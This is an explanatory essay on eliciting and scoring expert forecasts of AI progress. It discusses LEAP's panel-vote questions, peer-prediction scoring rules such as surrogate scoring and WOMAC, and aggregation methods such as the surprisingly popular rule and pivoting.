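| 4% | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% | 0% |
| 0% | Any | 23% | 0% |

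The expert who gives rapid progress a 50% chance may expect most of her colleagues to choose "moderate" even in the rapid scenario, perhaps because household robots lag behind. Her colleague who gives it no chance may expect nearly a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

The average answer also doesn't show whether experts expect the panel to be divided. If the average is 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid, all of them may expect the vote to split that way, or each may expect a nearly unanimous panel without knowing which scenario it will choose.

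Panel-vote questions can also understate disagreement about AI. Suppose half the experts give rapid progress a 5% chance and half give it 95%. If all of them expect 90% of panelists to say "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, the two groups will predict that 23.5% and 86.5% of the panel will say "rapid". The gap shrinks from 90 points to 63, and the variance between experts falls by about half. But if experts agree about AI and disagree about how their colleagues will vote, their answers will falsely suggest that they disagree about AI.

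### The correction

All of this assumes that respondents answered the question they were asked. titotal doubts that they did, because the question was three and a half pages long and nothing at the end reminded people what it was. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said on the forum that he had misread it. The survey page also didn't make the scoring clear. It referred respondents to instructions about the metrics the institute "may use", so an expert who expected a nearly unanimous panel could reasonably have given either the most likely share or the average share.

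After discussing the problem with titotal, the institute changed the report's three references to the question. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. Copies with the original wording are still online. The new wording is accurate, but it can't show which question each respondent had in mind, and titotal thinks this permanently limits what anyone can learn from the answers.

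The later survey of economists used the same three scenarios, and its report has a similar ambiguity. In one place, Karger and colleagues say respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. In another, they describe the answers as respondents' probabilities that each scenario will occur. The economists' average of 14% for rapid progress may therefore include their doubts about the panel. This probably doesn't change the main finding about GDP, because disagreement linked to the scenarios accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in forecasts for 2030. If asking respondents to predict a panel's verdict had halved that share, the true share would still be below 1%.

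### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute's main defence was that it wants to measure how accurate experts are. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without an agreed outcome the institute couldn't score anyone's forecast. A vote provides an outcome that everyone can check.

Ezra Karger, a co-author of the LEAP report, also argued that the panel's judgment is more trustworthy than any individual's. He imagined a panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's opinion is useless, but he may know his colleagues well enough to predict their votes, and the institute can reward him for accurate predictions.

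titotal accepts that this is useful but replies that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who says there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. Someone else may give the same answer because she thinks the panel votes at random.

This reply is convincing if the aim is to learn what experts believe about AI. Karger's design works for finding people who are good at predicting the panel, because the institute can score the predictions without knowing why people made them. The original report had used predictions about the panel as evidence of what experts believe about AI.

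Another forum user suggested that asking about other people can encourage honesty, since respondents may be more candid about an unpopular opinion when they attribute it to someone else. That works only if people's predictions about others reveal their own views, which is uncertain here. The user gave the Bayesian truth serum as an example, but it asks for people's own answers as well as their predictions.

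Karger also replied that the error didn't affect the results much, because each of the report's five main findings was based on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. But few of the other questions were about AI progress in general, and the institute had cited this one twice when it announced the results.

### Asking for both

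titotal's proposed remedy is to ask separately about AI and about the panel. Experts would first give their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice. Finally, they would say what share of the panel will agree with them if progress turns out, in their own judgment, to be rapid, and do the same for the other scenarios. titotal would drop one of the two questions about the panel if the set proved too complicated.

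The extra answers would help the team detect misunderstandings. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 23% if it doesn't. She should then predict that 37% of the panel will say "rapid" overall. If she predicts 23%, she has probably repeated her own probability by mistake, and the team could ask her about it while the survey is still open.

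titotal says that both questions about the panel can be scored, but the one about agreement is hard to score well. The team would have to ask the expert in 2030 whether progress had been rapid in order to know which of her predictions to use. If she had predicted that 80% would agree with her about rapid progress, and only 30% of the panel said "rapid", she could avoid a bad score by claiming that progress had been moderate. The probability that the panel will choose each scenario doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the vote.

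A team could still ask for the experts' own probabilities, even though there would be no outcome to compare them with. The same LEAP survey asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, such as credit cards or electricity. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that this question would never be resolved because it was inherently subjective. They asked respondents for their true beliefs and offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations.

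In other cases, the team wants to know what share of experts hold an opinion. LEAP's second survey listed weaknesses of AI that panelists had suggested in the first. It asked what percentage of expert panelists will agree, by the end of 2030, that each is a serious cognitive limitation, meaning one that still restricts AI's economic value or practical impact. Respondents are less likely to mistake this for a question about probability, since it is explicitly about how many experts will agree with a judgment.

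### The 2026 question about AGI

The spring 2026 survey avoided the confusion over shares by asking about a majority in its question on AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median answer was an 80% probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It doesn't mean that 80% of panelists will agree, or that 80% of experts expect AGI.

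A majority's verdict can be much closer to an expert's own belief than a share is. Suppose an expert gives an event a 23% chance and thinks that each panelist has an 80% chance of judging it correctly, whatever the others decide. Her expected share is

0.23 × 0.80 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 34%.

The majority on a panel of five would be right about 94% of the time, so her probability that most of them will say "yes" is 26%. With hundreds of panelists, it would be almost exactly 23%. But a larger panel doesn't help if its members all make the same mistake, such as misreading the definition.

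The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that the majority agrees before 2100. The overall chance of agreement by each date is the conditional chance multiplied by 80%, the chance that the majority agrees before 2100.

| Most panelists agree that AGI exists by | Chance if they agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

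The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The table's figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, and the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. But they show that the typical expert doesn't think AGI is more likely than not by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is also about 40%.

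All these dates are for when the panel agrees that AGI has arrived, which may be later than its arrival. If an expert expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept it, she should answer 2050. If she thinks the panel will be too easily impressed, she might give an earlier date for the vote than for AGI.

The institute's announcement again blurs this distinction. Its heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI itself and doesn't mention a vote. A footnote describes the predicted date as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile, and the footnote leaves out both the cost limit and the vote.

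### A panel that changes

Forecasters also have to predict who will be voting. According to the question about the three scenarios, the panel consisted of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. If the composition changes significantly, or LEAP is unavailable in 2030, the institute promises to recruit a panel with those proportions.

The makeup of the group had already changed considerably by the end of the third survey, when 339 experts had taken part. About 22% were computer scientists, 35% worked on policy, 22% came from industry and 20% were economists. Some of the difference may come from how the institute classified people who fit several groups, and it isn't clear whether the change is significant.

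Suppose 60% of computer scientists and 30% of everyone else will say "rapid" in 2030. The overall share of "rapid" answers would be 42% with the panel's stated composition and 37% with its later one, even if nobody changed their mind. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the professions.

Fixed proportions don't help if people with particular opinions leave. If 45 members of a panel of 100 think AGI exists and 55 don't, there is no majority for AGI. If 15 of the doubters then stop answering surveys, the believers have 45 of the remaining 85 votes, or 53%, and the question resolves "yes". This is a serious problem for forecasts about 2050 or 2099, since the institute set LEAP up to run for three years and most of the people who could settle the AGI question haven't yet joined a panel.

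### Changing standards

Even if the same people vote, they may apply different standards. To prevent this, the LEAP scenarios compare AI with the human professionals and publishing standards of 2025, and the AGI definition also uses human performance in 2025. Without such a reference point, panelists in 2040 might compare AI with professionals who have worked alongside it for years. The question about cognitive limitations is less protected against changing standards, because people used to better AI may start to regard smaller weaknesses as serious.

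The scenarios also combine abilities that may not develop together. If AI outperforms every freelance programmer but robots still struggle with dishwashers, some panelists may choose "rapid" because of the software and others "moderate" because of the robots. The panel would look divided even if everyone agreed about what AI could do. The survey noted that progress might be uneven and asked for the best overall match, but it didn't specify how much each ability should count.

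Bouchard's remaining objection was that the slow scenario is already very ambitious. Bouchard gave its capabilities less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and worried that presenting them as the slowest option would lead respondents to expect more progress. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. If experts can disagree this much about existing systems, a split vote in 2030 may partly reflect different interpretations of the scenario descriptions.

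A survey team could check for this by asking the panel to classify today's AI as well as predict the later vote. It could also describe an imaginary AI system in detail and have the panel judge it every year. If the share who called that system "rapid progress" fell from 60% to 40%, the team would know that the panel or its standards had changed, because the system had stayed the same.

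## Scoring many forecasts against a stand-in for the outcome

With a panel vote, the survey team still has to wait years for something to score forecasts against. If the team asks many questions at once, it can use the forecasts to build a stand-in for each outcome and score everyone on the day the survey closes. The experts give only their own forecasts and don't have to predict what their colleagues will say.

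### A crowd average in place of the outcome

The simplest version is proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017. It uses an ordinary proper scoring rule but replaces the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability, such as the average of the other experts' forecasts. Under the Brier score, an expert who forecasts p gets a penalty of (p − c)², where c is the estimate.

Suppose the event's true probability is q, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals q on average. The expected penalty is then

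(p − q)² + variance of c.

The expert's expected squared error against the real outcome would be (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The part that depends on her forecast is the same in both cases, so proxy scoring should rank experts in the same order as real outcomes would. It may also need fewer questions, because the proxy can vary less than the outcome. When q is 30%, the outcome has a variance of 0.21, whereas an estimate typically off by 10 points has a variance of 0.01.

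The plain average of a crowd's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore recommended moving it towards 0% or 100%. One way to do this is to convert each forecast into log odds, average them, double the result and convert it back into a probability. If every expert says 70%, this gives 84.5%.

That may be good enough for ranking experts, but paying them is harder, because each expert's expectation of the estimate has to equal her belief. In the two-state model, an expert with a favourable signal believes 70%, but she expects only 58% of her colleagues to say the same and the rest to say 30%. She therefore expects an average of 53%, which is her best report. Doubling the log odds raises it only to about 57%. An expert who understands the rule will therefore move her forecast towards the crowd's, as she would under reciprocal scoring.

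### Correcting for the stand-in's mistakes

Surrogate scoring rules correct the score for errors in the stand-in, which can be wrong fairly often. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, take the stand-in from a randomly chosen peer. If she answered yes or no, they use her answer. If she gave a probability of 70%, they draw a "yes" with a 70% chance. In a later version, published with Wang in 2020, they base the draw on the average forecast of all the peers.

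Write e₀ for the chance that the stand-in is "yes" when the truth is no, and e₁ for the chance that it is "no" when the truth is yes. Let S₁ be the expert's ordinary penalty if the event happens and S₀ her penalty if it doesn't. Her corrected penalty is

[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the stand-in is "yes",

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the stand-in is "no".

To check that this works, suppose the truth is yes. The stand-in is then "yes" with probability 1 − e₁ and "no" with probability e₁. Leaving out the shared denominator, the expected penalty is

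(1 − e₁)[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] + e₁[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]

= (1 − e₀ − e₁)S₁.

Dividing by the denominator leaves S₁, the penalty she would have received if the team had known the truth. The same steps give S₀ when the truth is no.

For example, an expert says there is an 80% chance that a model will reach a threshold. Her Brier penalty is 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. The stand-in has error rates of e₀ = 20% and e₁ = 30%, so the denominator is 0.5.

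| | Stand-in is "yes" | Stand-in is "no" | Average if the truth is yes | Average if the truth is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected penalty | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Corrected penalty | −0.32 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A negative penalty is a reward. Without the correction, an expert who believes the chance of "yes" is 80% would do best to report 60%, because that is the chance that the stand-in will be "yes".

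The correction makes individual scores noisier, and the noise averages out only over many questions. In this example, the gap between her two possible penalties grows from 0.6 to 1.2. If both error rates were 45%, the denominator would be 0.1 and the gap would be 6, so her score on any one question would depend mostly on luck.

Surrogate scoring improves on the original peer-prediction method because an expert does best to be honest even if her colleagues are not, as long as their answers carry some information about the truth and each expert uses the same strategy on every question. If all her colleagues always say "yes", then e₀ is 100% and e₁ is zero, which makes the denominator zero. The team can then tell that the answers are useless and pays nothing.

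### Estimating how often peers are wrong

The team doesn't know the error rates, but it can infer them from how often experts agree. Suppose models will reach 20% of the thresholds in a survey, and the experts' error rates are again 20% and 30%. A randomly chosen expert then says "yes" on 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30% of questions. Two experts both say "yes" on 13% of questions, and three all say "yes" on 7.5%. If their answers were unrelated to the truth, two would both say "yes" on 9% of questions and three on 2.7%.

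Let π be the share of thresholds that models will reach, a the chance that an expert says "yes" about one of these, and b the chance that she says "yes" about one of the others. The team knows that

πa + (1 − π)b = 0.30,

πa² + (1 − π)b² = 0.13,

πa³ + (1 − π)b³ = 0.075.

From these equations it can calculate

a + b = (0.075 − 0.30 × 0.13) / (0.13 − 0.30²) = 0.9,

ab = (0.30 × 0.075 − 0.13²) / (0.13 − 0.30²) = 0.14.

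The two numbers are therefore 0.7 and 0.2, but the equations don't show which is which. Either the experts are usually right and models will reach 20% of the thresholds, or the experts are usually wrong and models will reach 80%. Liu and Chen resolve this by assuming the team knows which answer is correct more often across the whole set. The calculation also assumes experts' mistakes are unrelated given the true answer, because otherwise the team would mistake shared errors for accuracy.

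Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of questions with known answers, about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the price of artworks. In one set about art prices, it estimated error rates of 13% and 57%, when the true rates were 13% and 61%. It did worse on general knowledge, estimating 35% and 31% when the true rates were 49% and 45%. Those participants were barely better than chance, so the denominator should have been 0.06, but the estimate was 0.34. Liu and Chen also scored more than 1,000 people who had forecast over 100 geopolitical events, and the surrogate scores roughly matched the true Brier scores.

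### Correlated agreement

If the team only wants to know whose answers are informative, it doesn't need the error rates. Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced in 2016, compares how often two experts' answers match on the same question with how often they would match if each expert were answering an unrelated question. In the example above, two honest experts both say "yes" on 13% of questions and both say "no" on 53%, so they match 66% of the time. If the team compares one expert's answer about robotics with the other's answer about mathematics, the answers match 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. The reward is the difference, 8 percentage points.

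| Behaviour of the two experts | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| One is honest, the other always says "no" | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both always say "no" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Under a simple payment for matching, an expert would earn more by always saying "no", since most thresholds are out of reach. Correlated agreement removes that gain because it deducts for matches between answers to different questions, and a fixed answer matches just as well there as on the same question.

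The full method rewards any pair of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. An expert who is always wrong therefore scores as well as one who is always right, because her answers contain the same information. This isn't a problem if experts do better than guessing.

Correlated agreement is harder to use with probabilities. One can treat a forecast of 70% as a 70% chance of answering "yes", but the reward is then twice the covariance between the two experts' forecasts. An expert who alternates between 30% and 70% could multiply her reward by 2.5 by saying 0% and 100% instead. The method can help rank experts who have already given honest probabilities, but paying them this way would encourage exaggeration.

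### Giving more weight to better forecasters

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used these scores to find the best forecasters in a crowd. They tested proxy scoring, surrogate scoring, correlated agreement and two related methods on 14 datasets. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of the crowd or the top ten people, whichever group was larger. They used the real outcomes only to check the results.

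The table shows average Brier scores across the 14 datasets. Wang and colleagues double the usual penalty, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.50.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of everyone | 0.290 |
| Average of everyone, moved away from 50% | 0.317 |
| Average of forecasters chosen by peer-based scores | 0.221 to 0.230 |

Depending on the scoring method, the selected group did significantly better than the plain average on eight to ten datasets and significantly worse on one. The choice among the five methods made little difference. About 60% of the people whom all five methods placed in the top 30% were among the most accurate 30%. On seven datasets, Wang and colleagues could also compare selection with an aggregation method based on predicted reports. Selection did better on three to five of these and significantly worse on none.

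The evidence is weaker for forecasting than the number of datasets suggests. Seven of the 14 are the quizzes that Liu and Chen used, which ask about existing facts. Four come from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events, and much of the improvement on these didn't require identifying the better forecasters. In one, the plain average scored 0.174, where lower is better. Moving everyone's average away from 50% reduced this to 0.080, and making the same adjustment to the selected forecasters' average reduced it to about 0.053.

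Selection can also make scores worse. In a quiz about art prices, the plain average scored 0.473, but the selected groups scored between 0.522 and 0.536, which is worse than always saying 50%. This is probably because participants tended to make the same mistake. In Liu and Chen's figures for that quiz, people were wrong about two thirds of the time on questions where one of the two possible answers was correct, rather than the other.

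### Peer-based scores and past accuracy

Selecting people by their past accuracy works better, if the team has the data. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared the two approaches for 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, averaging about 21 questions each, and tested how well various measures predicted accuracy on the other half. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

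| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecast on each question | 0.52 |
| Average size of changes to a forecast | 0.45 |
| Tests of fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Proxy scores did better than any other measure that doesn't need outcomes, and far better than asking people how expert they were, a common way to weight answers in surveys. The correlation between a forecaster's proxy scores on the two halves was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for accuracy. Proxy scores therefore measure something stable, but closeness to the crowd isn't quite the same as accuracy.

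The approach seems less reliable with fewer questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe another study, in which 175 people forecast 11 events. The correlation between proxy scores on some of the questions and accuracy on the rest was 0.44, and the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein didn't include surrogate scores in their own comparison because they thought small choices in adapting the method could greatly affect the results.

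All these forecasters wanted to be accurate, and the Good Judgment Project ranked them by their true Brier scores. If the project had rewarded them for being close to the crowd, some might have tried to guess the average forecast, and the correlation might have been lower than 0.60. An expert who can see the crowd's forecast could get a perfect proxy score by copying it.

### Using some outcomes to choose the peers

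When some outcomes are known, the team can combine them with peers' forecasts. *WOMAC* ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"; Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) penalises each forecaster by the squared distance between her forecast and the average forecast of her most accurate peers. To choose those peers for a given question, the organiser sets aside her own forecasts and measures everyone else's accuracy on the other questions. Using about the top 5% of forecasters worked best in practice.

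WOMAC is meant to reduce the role of luck in scoring. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, a skilled forecaster says 6%, and the event happens. An ordinary Brier score would penalize her heavily, but her best peers probably also gave a low figure, so her penalty under WOMAC would be small.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, using 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. They scored everyone on between 5 and 40 questions, then measured their accuracy on ten others. WOMAC scores predicted that accuracy better than ordinary Brier scores did, and the same was true of 304 people in another tournament. The researchers show that honesty would be the best strategy, under certain conditions, in a winner-take-all contest that scored people against the true probabilities, but they haven't proved this for WOMAC itself.

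WOMAC can't score a survey if none of its questions have resolved. A team could use benchmark results from the next year to choose the most accurate experts, then score forecasts for 2040 against the average of those experts' forecasts. This would help only if people who are accurate in the short run also have better judgment about distant capabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy was not correlated with beliefs about long-run risk.

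### Markets that settle themselves

Self-resolving prediction markets need only one question, but many participants. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast is used in place of the outcome. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one.

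If the previous trader said p, the new trader says q and the final forecast is r, she receives

r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.21 if the final figure is 84.5% and loses 0.26 if it is 30%. If all the traders repeat the opening forecast, they earn nothing.

The final forecast can replace the outcome because the last trader knows more. In the two-state model, the first trader has a favourable signal and says 70%. If only one trader follows, there is a 58% chance that he also has a favourable signal and raises the forecast to 84.5%, and a 42% chance that he lowers it to 50%. The first trader therefore expects a final forecast of

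0.58 × 84.5 + 0.42 × 50 = 70%,

which is what she believes already. Her expected payment is the same as if the team were going to reveal the truth.

However, she can also influence the final forecast. Suppose strong evidence has only a 10% chance under the common prior, and the first trader has an unfavourable signal. Her honest forecast is 4.5%, which earns her an expected payment of 0.020. She could instead pretend to have a favourable signal by forecasting 21%. The next trader would believe her and give a higher forecast than he should, which would raise her expected payment to 0.034.

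Lying is no longer profitable for her when enough well-informed traders follow. If their signals eventually reveal the truth, she expects to lose 0.087 by lying. This is why traders near the end receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough traders come between each scored forecast and the final one.

The proof assumes a common prior, conditional independence, and that every trader is a rational Bayesian who knows that the others are too. It also needs a large supply of people with new information. A market on a capability threshold might run out of them quickly if most experts have read the same papers and used the same models. The market is also poorly suited to measuring disagreement, because each forecast after the first incorporates the earlier ones, so the forecasts converge even if the experts' private impressions are far apart. To measure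 disagreement, the team would have to collect each expert's own report independently before the market opened.

### What a capability survey would need

The other methods in this section need each expert to answer dozens of questions. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 15 forecasts, and found little improvement in a tournament where people had typically made fewer than 40. The first LEAP report covered 18 questions, many of which asked for quantities instead of a yes or no.

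Surrogate scoring and correlated agreement assume that the questions are independent. A team could create more questions by asking whether a model will score at least 50%, 60% and 70% on one benchmark, but these wouldn't be independent, because a model that scores 70% has passed all three thresholds. Using different benchmarks doesn't fully solve this, because their results also tend to be correlated.

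The questions also have to be similar enough that the experts' error rates are the same on every question. This is hard to guarantee when some thresholds concern mathematics problems that a program can check and others concern whole occupations, because an expert may judge one kind well and the other poorly.

Even with similar questions, a period of rapid progress could change the error rates. Suppose the team estimates that peers miss 30% of the thresholds that models reach, as in the earlier example, but the true rate rises to 60% as progress speeds up. For a threshold that models reach, the expert who said 80% would get an average corrected penalty of 0.40, and one who said 20% would get 0.28. Scored against the actual outcome, their penalties would be 0.04 and 0.64, so the team would reward the wrong expert.

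This is a real possibility, since Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated recent AI progress. The team could update its error rates as short-term questions resolve, but those rates might not apply to thresholds decades away. If it then gave more weight to experts with good peer-based scores, it might exclude the few who had seen the change coming. The team should at least measure the spread across the whole panel before selecting anyone, because choosing experts close to the consensus will make the field look more united than it is.

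## Using predicted opinion to find a better group answer

Experts often realise that they are in a minority when they know something their colleagues don't, and a survey team can use this to find them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking people to predict how others will answer, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that more people give than the group predicted.

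The surprisingly popular rule is meant to identify the correct answer, and it sometimes selects the one that fewer people gave. A survey meant to describe the spread of opinion in the field has a different purpose. If 45% of a panel say yes and 55% say no, the survey should report those figures.

A majority vote can fail because it counts shared evidence once for every voter. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec distinguishes this shared evidence from what only small groups know. An expert who has tested an unreleased AI model may have much better evidence about a capability than her colleagues, but she has only one vote.

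### A minority that is right about a threshold

Suppose a team asks a large panel of experts whether AI will reach a capability threshold by 2030. The experts start out thinking yes and no are equally likely. They know that 45% of them will see enough evidence to say yes if AI is going to reach the threshold, and that 15% will say yes if it isn't.

An expert whose evidence leads her to say yes gives the threshold a probability of

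0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%,

and one who says no gives it

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.85) = 39.3%.

They therefore predict different shares of yes answers:

0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 15 = 37.5% if she says yes,

0.393 × 45 + 0.607 × 15 = 26.8% if she says no.

If AI is going to reach the threshold, 45% of the panel predict 37.5% and 55% predict 26.8%, so the average prediction is 0.45 × 37.5 + 0.55 × 26.8 = 31.6%.

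| | AI will reach the threshold | AI will not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 45% | 15% |
| Average predicted share | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Majority answer | No | No |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

The majority says no in both states, so it is wrong in one of them, while the surprisingly popular answer is right in both. An expert who isn't certain which state is true will predict a share of yes answers between 15% and 45%. The average prediction is therefore below the true share when that share is 45% and above it when it is 15%.

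The rule effectively lowers the share of yes votes needed for a "yes" verdict. If exactly 30% of the panel said yes, the average prediction would also be 30%, so any larger share makes yes the surprisingly popular answer.

### Why the team can't rely on confidence

In this example, the team could get the same result by asking experts how sure they are, because the average probability is 55% if AI will reach the threshold and 45% if it won't. But this works only because the experts initially considered the two states equally likely. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence can't identify the right answer in general, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational respondents.

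They illustrate this by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The table gives the figures from their model.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share who would say yes if the other answer were correct | 95% | 17% |
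| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence but different predictions. People know that almost everyone would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, so they expect more than 67% to say yes. In the researchers' actual survey, most people who wrongly chose Philadelphia thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who answered correctly expected to be in the minority.

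### How accurate the predictions have to be

The rule can give the right answer even when some predictions are bad. If each expert in the threshold example considers only the state she thinks more likely, those who say yes will predict 45% and the others 15%. The average prediction is 28.5% if AI will reach the threshold and 19.5% if it won't, and the rule is right in both cases. Experts who have no idea what to predict may guess 50%, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. Nearly three quarters of the panel would have to do this before the rule wrongly gave "no".

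A mistake that everyone shares is more damaging. Suppose the experts overestimate their colleagues' optimism, and expect 65% to say yes if the answer is yes and 35% if it is no. If 45% actually say yes, the experts' average prediction will be about 50%, so the rule will choose no, as the mistaken majority did. The rule requires experts to know roughly how common each opinion would be in each case. That seems easier for a question about a state capital than for one about an AI capability that nobody has observed yet.

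Experts can also manipulate the result by making dishonest predictions. If everyone who says yes predicts that nobody else will, yes needs only about 21% of the vote, instead of 30%, to become the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, which pays for accurate predictions.

In a small panel, chance can noticeably shift the share of experts who say yes. If the expected share were 45%, fewer than 30% of a 20-expert panel would still say yes about 6% of the time.

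With more than two possible answers, several may be more common than predicted. In the earlier invented example about dates, both "2041–2060" and "after 2060 or never" were. Prelec and colleagues have a version that chooses between such answers by comparing what each group of voters predicts about the others. It assumes that people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to rankings, which a survey could use to ask in what order AI will reach several milestones. Five milestones have 120 possible orders, too many for anyone to predict each one's share of the votes, so this version needs only partial votes and predictions.

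Even in theory, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the panel's evidence. If nobody on the panel has evidence of a coming breakthrough, the predictions can't reveal it. Prelec and colleagues therefore recommend asking which answer is more likely given current evidence.

### Moving an average forecast

For probabilities and quantities, Palley and Soll proposed a method called pivoting in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). The team asks each expert for her own forecast and a prediction of the other experts' average forecast. If the actual average is higher than the experts predicted, the team sets its estimate above that average, and if it is lower, the team sets its estimate below it.

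The formula is

estimate = f̄ + k(f̄ − ḡ),

where f̄ is the average forecast, ḡ is the average prediction of other people's forecasts, and k determines how far to move.

For example, experts might forecast the percentage of tasks on a new benchmark that the best model will complete next year. Published results suggest 40%, and everyone has read them. Half the experts have also run their own tests, which point to 60% on average. If these experts give both sources equal weight, they forecast 50% on average. The rest forecast 40%, so the average forecast, f̄, is 45%.

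Because there are many independent tests, the combined evidence is much stronger than the published results, and the best forecast is about 60%. The simple average is too low because it gives too much weight to the published results, which everyone has read.

The experts who haven't run tests expect the average forecast to be 40%. The testers now think the true figure is about 50%, and they expect other testers to forecast 45%, halfway between the published figure and their own estimate. Since only half the panel has run tests, they predict an overall average of 42.5%. This makes ḡ 41.25%, which is 3.75 points below f̄.

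| Value of k | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (simple average) | 45% |
| 1 (minimal pivoting) | 48.75% |
| 2 (neutral pivoting) | 52.5% |
| 4 (ideal value in this example) | 60% |

The ideal k is 1 divided by the product of the share of experts who have private evidence and the weight they give it. Both are one half here, so the ideal k is 4. The team normally knows neither number. Palley and Soll's minimal pivoting uses a k of 1, the smallest value that can be ideal.

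In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) argues for a k of 2. Since the ideal k is never below 1, the best estimate is always at least one gap (f̄ − ḡ) away from the simple average. A k of 2 can therefore overshoot by at most one gap, and in that worst case the simple average is off by the same amount in the other direction. Rilling proves that 2 is the largest k whose expected squared error never exceeds the simple average's, assuming a large panel that fits the model. Neutral pivoting can give probabilities above 100%, such as 120% when f̄ is 90% and ḡ is 75%, so the team has to cap them at 100%.

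Pivoting also works in the earlier threshold example, but its effect is small. With a k of 1, it raises the average probability from 55% to 60% if AI will reach the threshold and lowers it from 45% to 40% if it won't.

Other methods don't use a fixed k. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) uses the two answers to calculate a different weight for each person's forecast. Peker's surprising overshoot method (2023) uses the share of experts who predicted too high an average. If 30% did, the estimate is the 70th percentile of the experts' own forecasts.

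All these methods need each respondent's own answer and their prediction of how others will answer. In its question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, LEAP asked only what share of the panel would choose each scenario, so these methods don't work on the responses.

### Tests on facts and prices

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions. Students judged statements about state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, and dermatologists decided whether skin lesions were malignant. Art professionals and students estimated whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions for which the researchers also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

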